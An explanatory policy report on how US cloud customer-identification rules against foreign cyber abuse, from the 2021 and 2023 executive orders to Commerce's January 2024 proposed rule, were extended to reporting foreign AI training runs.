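# How US customer identification rules for cyber abuse were extended to AI training

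## Identity checks for rented servers, 2015 to 2021

"Know your customer" rules, which banks have followed for decades, require a business to verify its customers' identities and keep the evidence. In January 2021 President Donald Trump ordered the US Department of Commerce to write such rules for American companies that rent out computing power, so that investigators could trace foreign hackers who work from US servers. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the same definitions and legal powers to add a second requirement, that the companies report foreign customers who train very large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Commerce published a proposed rule covering both requirements in January 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

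### Renting a server, and leaving it

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021) defined infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as any product that offers processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice, including the operating system. For example, a shopkeeper in Lisbon who wants a website might pay a hosting company in Virginia ten dollars a month for a virtual private server. The company splits one physical machine into many virtual ones and gives her control of one, with its own internet address. She installs the shop software, and the company keeps the power on and replaces broken disks. The definition also includes free trials and whole machines that a single customer rents, so it covers everything from the ten-dollar server to a hall full of AI processors.

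Many customers rent servers through a reseller and never deal with the company that owns the machine. The reseller opens an account with the provider and sells some or all of the capacity to others. The provider's records then show the reseller's name, and only the reseller can identify who uses the server. Foreign resellers might not track identity at all, according to the Department of Commerce's later proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

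NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a working draft from the committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, describes attackers who set up servers within hours or minutes, dismantle them after use and start again with another provider. Some pay as ordinary customers. Others use stolen credit cards or identities, or take over a legitimate customer's account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* notes that criminals trade stolen logins for this purpose, often for dormant accounts. Attackers can use the servers to store stolen files, host malicious software, or send instructions to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. They also benefit from using servers in the United States because the traffic looks domestic to the people defending American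 networks.

Six weeks after Trump signed his order, Microsoft's *New nation-state cyberattacks* (2021) described Hafnium, a state-sponsored group that operates from China but mainly uses virtual private servers leased in the United States. Hafnium attacked Exchange Server, email software that many organisations run on their own machines. It got in with stolen passwords or through previously undiscovered flaws, then planted a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of the compromised machine. It used that control from its rented American servers to steal data. Researchers at Volexity and Dubex alerted Microsoft to parts of the activity.

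An investigator tracing an attack from a rented server usually starts with the victim's logs, which show the server's internet address. The address belongs to a hosting company, and the investigator serves that company with a subpoena, warrant or court order for its records. According to NSTAC, a hosting provider may hold billing details, a record of where the customer logged in from, and a list of other servers the same customer bought. But the login address may belong to a virtual private network, which hides the customer's real location. The attacker may also have wiped the server and moved on before the legal papers arrive, and the name on the account may be false or belong to a reseller abroad.

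### The emergency of 2015

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 provides the power to intervene in these transactions. It allows a president to regulate or block dealings that involve foreign persons, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Obama (2015) declared such an emergency in *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, which he signed on 1 April 2015 as Executive Order 13694. He found that cyber attacks by people abroad posed "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to the security, foreign policy and economy of the United States.

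Obama used the power narrowly. He froze any property within American reach that belonged to people whom the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, held responsible for certain serious attacks. These included attacks on critical infrastructure, significant disruption of computer networks, and significant theft of money, trade secrets or personal data. The law firm Perkins Coie (2015) explained that the appeal was access to the assets of people abroad who had otherwise been difficult to reach. Obama also chose not to require advance warning, reasoning that people could move their money instantly if warned, which would defeat the freeze.

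To impose such a freeze, officials have to know whose property to block, but rented servers help attackers remain anonymous. Trump's order addressed that problem under the same declared emergency. Its legal basis also helps explain why the order covered only foreign customers, although an American criminal can rent the same server for the same purpose. The order counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so it would not cover a Romanian citizen renting a server from a hotel room in Chicago.

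### The 2021 order

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 (the 2021 order) on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations that used three tools.

The first would require providers to verify the identity of a foreign person who opened an account or kept an existing one, to a minimum standard that Commerce would set. It would also require them to keep records, including identity and payment details and a log of the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. The Secretary could exempt a provider for reasons that included following good security practices against abuse.

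The third tool, "special measures", let the Secretary bar or restrict accounts on either of two findings. The Secretary could find that a significant number of people in a foreign jurisdiction obtained or resold US services used for malicious activity, or that a particular foreign person had "a pattern of conduct" of that kind. Trump told the Secretary to consider whether the United States had a mutual legal assistance treaty with a jurisdiction before making a finding against it. Police usually use these treaties to request evidence from other countries. The Secretary also had to weigh the damage to American providers and to legitimate business, and could not impose any special measure until 180 days after the identity rules became final.

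The order covered "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which it defined as unauthorized acts that seek to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information in them. The whole design depends on such acts having a victim. A provider checks a customer's identity on the first day, but nobody needs to open the file until somebody discovers an attack and traces it to an address. The records then connect the address to an account, the account to a means of payment and, with luck, the payment to a person. Special measures also depend on past behaviour, since the Secretary must first find that people in a place, or one person, have misused the service. The provider never has to work out what its customers are doing, because the accounts worth examining are identified from the harm already done.

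Trump also named deterrence as a purpose. An attacker who expects investigators to find him may well go elsewhere, but the rules can deter attackers only to the extent that investigators can trace them.

On the day of signing, his national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), stated that abuse of American IaaS had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years". He offered no evidence, and the claim is hard to believe if taken literally. Two years later, NSTAC found that nobody had a good understanding or record of how common such abuse was. Cases like Hafnium show that foreign attackers do rent American servers, but the share of all incidents they account for remained unknown.

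### What the industry answered

Commerce missed the 180-day deadline. On 24 September 2021 it issued *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, an advance notice that puts questions to the public before a rule is proposed. In question 14, officials conceded the main weakness of identity checks, that foreign attackers can often obtain fake names, government documents and other identification, which makes it harder for providers to verify anyone quickly. They asked whether continued scrutiny of accounts might achieve more than a check at sign-up.

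The Department of Commerce received 21 comments. It reported that many commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of services, and that they generally favoured verifying all prospective customers. Providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, but their practices otherwise differed. Most commenters expected new costs. Many hoped to earn an exemption through good security practice, while others opposed exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the order.

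The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* made the economic case for a rule. A provider that sells anonymous accounts does not bear the full cost of its customers' crimes, so it has too little reason to check their identities. The Center recommended a minimal check at the start and repeated checks afterwards, which would be enough for courts and police in most cases.

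Others doubted that the checks would catch serious attackers. BSA (2021), a trade association for software companies, quoted Commerce's admission about fake documents and concluded that the rule would burden American firms without addressing the problem. It argued, as Friedman (2021) reported in *Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse*, that attackers skilled enough to strike from US servers, many of them backed by a government, are also skilled enough to evade data collection. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wrote in *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) that attackers could get around the checks with stolen payment details, shell companies, or verified accounts bought on the black market. It added that foreign customers can claim to be American, so a provider cannot single them out unless Americans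 prove their identity as well. Voci (2021), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the order's goal but argued that the order would fall short of it and hurt American providers abroad.

These critics mostly represented companies that would have paid for the checks, or shared those companies' outlook. NSTAC, which concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse, may have had a similar bias, since The Record reported that Amazon, a large cloud provider, had co-led the work. Their argument that checks would not reduce abuse is still a serious one for state-backed groups, which can afford good forgeries, but it is weaker for careless criminals. Even when a customer gives a false name, a reused payment card or login address can link one abandoned server to the next, so a rule could help investigators after an attack even if it failed to reduce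 attacks. NSTAC heard of no rigorous study of the trade-offs in trying to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones, so both sides relied largely on what seemed plausible.

### Measuring the training of an AI model

AI training was not part of this debate in 2021. When Biden extended the framework to AI training two years later, he used training compute to decide which projects were large enough to matter. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

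An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes integer operations, which involve only whole numbers, from floating-point operations, which make up most of the computation in training. Floating-point operations use numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent.

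For a language model, engineers commonly estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the text it learns from. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations, a six followed by 22 zeros. The formula assumes that every parameter is active for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, engineers count only the active ones.

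Regulators use the amount of training compute as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The measure is rough, since better data or methods can produce the same abilities with less compute.

The 2021 framework relied on a system for tracing wrongdoers, and it is unclear whether such a system can also detect lawful AI training. When email is stolen, someone looks for the thief, and a successful search ends in a provider's customer records. A foreign company that rents American processors, trains a model on them and pays its bill may have broken no law and injured nobody, so no complaint directs an investigator to its account. Instead, the provider would have to notice the training.

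## How the 2023 order added AI training to the cyber rules

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which set AI policy for the federal government, from safety testing to civil rights. Its subsections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d) extended the cloud rules of 2021. Both required the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, so providers would have no new duty until Commerce finalized a rule.

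### Reports on foreign training runs

In subsection 4.2(c) of the order, Biden found that the cyber emergency declared in 2015 called for further steps against foreign hackers who use American servers. The steps were meant to increase record-keeping on foreign transactions and to help investigators. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to propose the regulations.

The main duty, in section 4.2(c)(i), would require a provider to report to Commerce whenever a foreign person did business with it to train a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" could be used in malicious cyber activity (a reportable model, for short). The report would have to name the foreign person and state that the training run existed. The Secretary could ask for more information.

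The rule applied even when neither the customer nor the model was suspicious. A national telephone company building a chatbot in its own language would be covered on the same terms as a military hacking unit if its model was large enough. The rule also required no proof that the model could break into a computer, because "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for harm were enough.

In section 4.2(c)(iii), Biden left it to the Secretary to turn that phrase into technical conditions and revise them as needed. Until then, an interim test covered any model that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a sufficiently powerful computing cluster. The test didn't consider whether a model could help with malicious activity, so it would have covered even a model that only forecast the weather, if it met both conditions.

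The order covered foreign resellers in a separate clause, 4.2(c)(ii). Suppose a developer in São Paulo rents processors from a reseller in Singapore, and the machines belong to a company in Oregon. Commerce has little direct power over the reseller, so the clause relied on the Oregon company's control over supply. The Oregon company would have to forbid the reseller to sell its service unless the reseller reported every such training run by a foreign customer. It would then pass the reports on to Commerce. This method still depended on the reseller noticing the training and choosing to report a paying customer.

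### Identity checks by resellers

Subsection 4.2(d) gave the Secretary 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to propose a different duty, under which providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of every foreign person who opened or kept an account. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements On AI Technologies* (2023) pointed out that Trump's order had not specifically addressed verification by resellers. That order had told providers to check their own customers, without specifying what a reseller had to know about the people using its account.

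The resellers would keep the same kinds of records that Trump had wanted providers to keep, and limit other people's access to those records. The Secretary could again grant exemptions, this time for a particular reseller, type of account or type of customer. The Secretary also had to avoid placing an undue burden on resellers.

These requirements do not depend on AI. The checks would apply to a foreign customer with a ten-dollar web server or a hall full of processors, and the records are the kind that investigators need after an attack. Biden was closing a gap in the 2021 framework that hackers could already use. Subsection 4.2(c) was the real departure, because providers would have to report customers who had not harmed anyone and might never do so.

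### Why Biden used the language of hacking

A president who uses IEEPA must report to Congress. On the day he signed the order, Biden notified Congress of the legal basis for the two subsections in a letter to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. He wrote that they addressed the continuing cyber emergency and "developments in associated technologies". He gave no other reason for bringing AI training under that emergency.

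Trump's equivalent letter (White House, 2021) concerned the use of American servers by "foreign malicious cyber actors". Biden described new requirements for foreign persons who use those servers, "including to train" large models. He did not explain how training a model contributes to cyber attacks, but there is a reasonable argument that it can. A model that automatically finds and exploits software flaws could help attackers strike more targets, a danger Biden listed elsewhere in the order.

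Section 3(k) of the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful cyber operations, and models that evade human control. Of these three dangers, only the cyber one appears in the duty for cloud providers.

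The wording of IEEPA may explain why Biden had to present the reporting duty as a measure against cyber attacks. Under 50 U.S.C. 1701(b), a president may use the Act's powers only against the threat for which the emergency was declared. They "may not be exercised for any other purpose", and a new threat requires a new declaration. Biden relied on the emergency that Obama had declared over cyber attacks, which could not have justified a rule against biological weapons.

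The thresholds in the order fit this explanation. For the separate duty on AI developers, Biden set a second interim threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. Section 4.2(c) has no such threshold. A provider whose foreign customer trained a biological model with 10²⁴ operations would have had nothing to report, although an American developer of the same model would have met the lower threshold. Biden was apparently worried enough about biological models to single them out in one subsection, and the limits of the cyber emergency are a natural reason why he didn't set a lower threshold for them in the next.

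He also matched the wording of the duty on developers to the law behind it. He based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, and justified it by "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". The Act's definition of national defence, as quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, covers military production, homeland security and critical infrastructure.

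Legal commentators confirm the link between the cloud duties and the cyber emergency, but they saw other uses for the reports. The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces both subsections to Obama's declaration, but describes the main benefit as preventing foreign companies from renting AI chips through the cloud to get around export controls on them. Arnold & Porter likewise expected the reports to help Commerce refine its export controls. Neither 4.2(c) nor Biden's letter mentioned export controls. These readings suggest that the reports would have served purposes beyond countering cyber abuse, though the readings are the lawyers' own assessments of what the rule would do.

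Biden could legally have declared a new emergency over AI or widened an old one instead. Four months later, he widened a 2019 emergency over technology supply chains in his order on foreign access to Americans' sensitive data (White House, 2024). So IEEPA explains why he had to use cyber language once he had chosen the cyber emergency, but not why he chose that emergency.

Biden probably added AI training to the cyber rules partly because it was convenient. Commerce was already working on a rule for cloud providers, and he could reuse Trump's definitions of a foreign person, a provider and an account. He may also have considered cyber attacks the most pressing danger from foreign models. These motives are inferred, because neither his letter nor the legal commentary includes an explanation from anyone who drafted the order.

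In February 2026, after Trump had revoked the 2023 order, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the majority separated the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress. A requirement to report foreign transactions is much closer to the Act's ordinary use than a tariff is, since the Act expressly lets a president investigate and regulate such transactions. The ruling therefore gives little reason to think that the order's requirements for cloud providers exceeded the Act.

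### The separate duty on developers

Biden could not use IEEPA to cover an American company training a model on its own machines, because that training need not involve any foreign person. He instead used the Defense Production Act in sections 4.2(a) and (b) to cover developers and the owners of large computing clusters.

| | Cloud providers, 4.2(c) | Developers and cluster owners, 4.2(a) and (b) |
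|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A US provider, about a foreign customer | A company, about its own models; a company or individual, about its own cluster |
| What they report | At least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run | Training plans, ownership and protection of the model's parameters, and safety test results; for clusters, location and computing power |
| Dangers in view | Malicious cyber activity | Weapons, cyber operations, loss of human control and other serious risks |
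| Legal power | IEEPA, through the 2015 emergency | Defense Production Act |
| Instruction to Commerce | Propose regulations within 90 days | Require reports within 90 days |

Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report. A developer knows what it is training, how it protects the model and how the model performed in tests, whereas a cloud provider would report little more than a name and the fact of a training run. The government would therefore learn far more about a model from an American developer than from a foreign developer's cloud provider.

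Commerce also acted faster on the developer duty. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, Commerce announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, without publishing the details. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, did not propose regulations for these reports until September 2024, again relying on the Defense Production Act.

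The legal dispute centred on that Act. Biden did not specify which of its provisions he was using, but the memorandum identifies section 705, which lets the government collect information from industry. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, so a permanent duty to report was unusual. BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The memorandum calls the main public objections legally dubious, including the claim that the Act concerns production and not restriction, but it acknowledges a concern about executive overreach. In March 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House Oversight Committee was divided over whether Biden had abused his power.

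Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, took a narrower view of what either law allows. They concluded that courts would probably reject both IEEPA and the Defense Production Act as a basis for a president to force American AI companies to submit their models for government review before release. This does not settle the question of the 2023 reports, because submitting a model is a much heavier demand than describing one, but it does show why Biden could not easily have combined the two duties under a single law.

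The cloud duties caused much less controversy, according to the memorandum. Presidents had already used IEEPA several times against foreign cyber threats, and the customers providers would report were foreigners. Biden avoided much of the argument about government power over American AI companies by describing the duties as another cyber measure.

### A scheme designed for AI

The same month, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed customer checks designed for AI development from the start. Egan and Heim wanted the government to know who was building the most capable models, so that it could spot dangerous advances early and apply export controls more precisely. They argued that cloud access is easier to control than chips, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, while a government cannot retrieve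 one that has left the country.

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover customers of any nationality who used enough computing power. It might eventually include technology companies that train models on their own machines, though they thought this would probably need new legal authority. They proposed starting at roughly the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. The government would review it regularly with industry, lowering it if developers learned to do more with less computing power, or raising it if society became better at managing the risks.

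Providers could apply the threshold without reading a customer's code or data. They already record how many hours a customer uses each type of chip for billing, and they can convert those hours into an approximate number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would complete its checks before the customer crossed the threshold, or cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use far less computing power than the largest developers, and customers usually negotiate orders on that scale with a sales team anyway.

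Besides collecting a name and payment card, a provider would identify the customer company's directors and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would ask for a general description of the project and watch for signs that the customer was doing something else. It would report a customer to the government only if they matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

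Egan and Heim borrowed these ideas from banking, but they also saw problems there. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money between accounts or days to stay below the limit. A developer could divide a training project in the same way. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to look for one customer behind several accounts and to share information with competitors, using methods that protect privacy. They asked the government to clarify whether antitrust law would allow this sharing. Enforcement also mattered, as banks had largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

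Egan and Heim suggested that Commerce might build on Trump's 2021 order, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above the AI threshold. Biden's two subsections have roughly that structure, although there is no evidence that he took it from their paper. He also had cloud providers do the checks, used computing power to determine when the AI requirements applied, and let Commerce revise the threshold.

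Biden's 2023 order left out most of what would have made the upper tier thorough, including any mention of beneficial owners, warnings below the threshold, risk profiles or cooperation between providers. The Secretary could have added some of these, since the order allowed Commerce to demand further information, but the limit to foreign customers was harder to change under IEEPA. Because of that limit, a foreign developer could avoid the rules by renting through a subsidiary organised under American law, which counts as a US person in the 2021 definitions that Biden adopted. Egan and Heim's ownership check was meant to find the parent company.

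The two schemes would also have given the government different information. Biden's order called for a report on every foreign customer who trained a reportable model, however harmless, and none on American customers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would have kept most customers' details to themselves and reported the risky customers, including Americans. This would have been less intrusive for an ordinary foreign developer but, unlike Biden's order, would have required providers to judge which customers were dangerous.

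Egan and Heim's proposal would also have let providers and regulators stop a training run. Under 4.2(c), the provider would file its report and the training could continue. The special measures in Trump's order still allowed the Secretary to bar an account, but only after finding that the customer or its country was linked to malicious cyber activity. The Secretary would have no grounds to bar a developer if neither the developer nor its country had a record of such activity.

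## What the January 2024 proposal asked cloud providers to do

BIS filed its proposal two days before Biden's deadline, and it was published on 29 January 2024 in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. The proposal would implement both Trump's order and Biden's order in one set of regulations, numbered §§ 7.300 to 7.310. The public had until 29 April to comment.

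Commerce proposed the rule but did not adopt it, so no provider ever had to meet the requirements described below. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024), a law firm's client alert, noted that the draft imposed no immediate obligations. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

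### Checking who the customer is

The proposal would require every US provider of IaaS to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP) setting out how it collects, verifies and keeps customers' identity data. US resellers would need one too, but they could adopt their supplier's program. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would not count as US providers.

Commerce read the definition of IaaS broadly, to include content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services (which relay a user's traffic) and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numerical one). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting companies and other internet businesses, objected that the definition requires customers to be able to install software of their choice, which customers of these services cannot do. The wording supports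 that objection. The three services are also of little use for training an AI model, so Commerce probably had attackers in mind when it decided what to include.

Under the January 2024 proposal, a US cloud provider renting even a ten-dollar server to a foreign individual would need the customer's full legal name, street address, email address, telephone number and payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also need to know where the customer would use the server, and would have to log the internet addresses used to manage the account, with the date and time of each visit. The Commerce Department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome.

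If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised "substantial control" over it or owned at least 25 percent of it, the same threshold that Egan and Heim had used. This would partly close the gap in Biden's order that let a foreign developer rent through an American subsidiary. An account would fall outside the rules only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, so a Delaware company owned by a businessman in Dubai would face the checks. The case is less clear for a subsidiary of a foreign corporation with thousands of small shareholders, because there may be no individual who owns a quarter of it. The provider would then have to decide whether anyone exercised substantial control, and Commerce was still asking for comments on what that phrase meant.

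The provider would verify all this before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed "a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If it could not form that belief, its program would have to set out when it would refuse the account and on what terms the customer could use the service while the checks continued. Allowing use during the checks is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify first, and Commerce asked the public whether to allow it at all.

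The proposal would not have required providers to verify the identities of American customers, but providers would still have had to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish that those customers were American. *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes the program at one point as verifying US customers but later notes that providers need not do so. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a provider could be confident that a customer was not foreign only by verifying everyone, and ITIF had raised much the same problem in 2021. Commerce did not specify what evidence would be enough to show that a customer was American, so a cautious provider might well have checked all its customers.

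The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, to give investigators time to ask for them. It would not routinely send the records to the government, but it would send Commerce a certification form. The form would describe how the provider checked customers and detected abuse, give its number of customers, list its foreign resellers and account for any foreign customers it had failed to verify. Each year the provider would update the form and confirm that it had revised its program to reflect new services and threats. Commerce could also ask for the written program, and the provider would have to hand it over within ten days.

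Foreign resellers would have to run the same kind of program, and the American provider would collect and submit their certifications. If the provider received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it would have to start closing the reseller's account. The provider would have 30 days to end the relationship if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Commerce expected to give providers up to a year after a final rule to set up these arrangements.

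### Reporting a training run

Section 7.308 would require a provider to report any covered transaction it had "knowledge" of. This standard, taken from export controls, includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable. A covered transaction is a dealing "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that results, or could result, in the training of a reportable AI model. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for such models in later notices.

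Commerce added "could result" to the wording of Biden's order, which extended the duty to deals that might lead to training. It gave four examples of how this would work.

Under the proposal, a foreign company's agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines is a covered transaction if the planned model meets the technical conditions, even if training has not begun.

In the second example, an American company buys shares in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for the American company's computing service. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a reportable model, the investment is a covered transaction. The investor would have to report it even though the foreign company has not bought computing power in the usual sense, because Commerce defined a transaction as any transfer of value, including an investment or a merger.

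In the third case, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the original plan does not meet the technical conditions. After training starts, the method changes or the company learns something about the model's abilities, which gives it reason to believe that the model will meet them. The deal becomes a covered transaction at that point, so a single check at the start would not be enough.

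In the fourth example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building someone else owns. The company has to report, but the building's owner does not.

The third and fourth examples stretch the idea of a cloud provider because the American company does the training itself, whereas IaaS is defined as a service on which customers run their own software. The company would also know what it was training. None of the examples covers a foreign customer who rents a large number of processors without saying why.

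The contents of the report show how much of the AI duty came from the identity rules:

| | Identity record, § 7.302 | AI report, § 7.308 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A foreign customer applies for an account | The provider has knowledge of a covered transaction |
| Information about the customer | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone, internet addresses and beneficial owners | The same, including the ultimate beneficial owner |
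| Information about the training | None | Estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, training practices, chip model, protection of the model's weights, and security incidents |
| When it is due | Before the account opens | Within 15 days |
| Who receives it | The provider keeps it | Commerce |

The report would describe how the model's weights, its learned parameters, were stored and who could access them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The report would also list any security breach or insider incident in the previous four years that had given someone unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or caused other serious damage. Commerce did not specify whether it meant the provider's practices and incidents or the customer's. The proposal's line about chips is garbled ("the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators"), but it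 presumably refers to the type of AI accelerator, the specialised processor used for training.

The proposal's introduction describes a report not much longer than the minimum in Biden's order, but the text of § 7.308 would require considerably more. It includes questions about model weights similar to those Biden wanted American developers to answer, though it would not require the results of safety tests.

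### From São Paulo to Washington

Suppose the developer in São Paulo signs a contract with its reseller in Singapore on 1 March, and the reseller knows that the model will be reportable. The reseller must report to the Oregon company that owns the machines within 15 days, by 16 March. The Oregon company must file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the contract, by 31 March. If the developer had rented directly from the Oregon company, that company would have had only 15 days to file.

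Under § 7.308, Commerce could then ask about any activities or risks that raise national security concerns. If it sent questions on 10 April, the Oregon company would have to answer by 25 April, even though it might need to get the facts from São Paulo through Singapore. The company would also have 15 days to correct a report after learning that it contained an error.

The provider's 30 days run from the transaction, not from the day the reseller's report arrives, so a reseller that uses its full 15 days leaves the provider with 15. These deadlines do not work if the reseller finds out late. If it learned only on 20 April that a 1 March contract was for a reportable model, its own deadline would be 5 May, because the reseller's period can start when it gains knowledge. Read literally, the proposal would still have set the provider's deadline at 31 March, nearly three weeks before anybody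 knew there was something to report. Commerce could have fixed this in a final rule, and it is hard to imagine officials punishing a provider for missing such a deadline.

The reseller would have its own reason to hesitate, because its report would give the Oregon company the name, contact details and payment details of a large customer that the Oregon company might prefer to serve directly. A provider that found signs of a missing report would have to notify the reseller and ask for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller still failed to comply, the provider would have to suspend service until it received adequate assurances. Suspension is milder than the penalty for neglecting identity checks, which could end the relationship.

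### Where the two duties join

Besides the reseller chain, Commerce reused the list of customer data from § 7.302. Section 7.308 repeats it almost word for word, including an explanation that internet addresses help with "ongoing verification" of who controls the account. That explanation makes sense for a file that a provider updates over several years, but less sense for a report due 15 days after a deal.

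Both duties also carried the same penalties, under § 7.309. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Because the civil maximum rises with the value of large transactions, it could be much higher for AI training. The maximum would be about $250,000 for a violation involving a ten-dollar server, but $100 million for a missed report on a $50 million training contract.

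The purpose clause, § 7.300, cites Biden's order but never mentions AI training. It lists three aims: to have providers keep records and verify foreign customers so that police can request the records, to prevent foreigners from using American services for malicious cyber activity, and to safeguard national security. The reports on AI training could fit under national security, although almost any rule of this kind could. Commerce included Trump's order in the formal list of legal authorities for the regulations but left out Biden's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), quoted Under Secretary Alan Estevez as saying that the rule "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". It presented AI training as one of the things such actors might do with American cloud services, although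 the reporting duty did not depend on any suspicion of an attack.

The term "red flag" has a similar problem. Commerce defined it as a pattern or activity that indicates the possible existence of malicious cyber activity, but also asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a reportable model. Training a model is not malicious cyber activity, so under this definition there could be no red flags for it. A stolen credit card is a red flag for abuse, for example, but a developer training a large model may pay with a valid card. Commerce would have needed a second definition, based on signs of large-scale training.

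The definition of a transaction has the same gap. It includes any arrangement designed to get around § 7.307, which contains the special measures against people and places linked to cyber attacks, but does not mention arrangements designed to get around § 7.308. If a developer split one training project between several accounts, each deal would still be a transfer of value, so the definition would cover it. However, Commerce provided no rule for adding the deals together, which was the problem Egan and Heim had taken from banking.

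The proposal also left unclear whether providers had to report training done through American accounts for foreign clients. Once a provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, § 7.302 would exempt the account from all the regulations, including § 7.308. But § 7.308 covers transactions made on behalf of a foreign person. Suppose a Texan consultancy with only American owners rents processors and trains a model for a client in France. The cloud provider could argue that the consultancy's account is exempt, while Commerce could argue that the work is on behalf of a foreign person. The fourth example suggests that the consultancy might have to file its own report if it counts as an IaaS provider, but it is doubtful that it does.

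### The exemption for good security

In § 7.306, Commerce offered the exemption that many companies had asked for in 2021. A provider could set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, under which it would look for red flags, respond to them and keep its methods up to date. It might respond by watching an account, contacting the customer, closing the account or calling the police. Its board of directors or a senior manager would have to approve and oversee the program.

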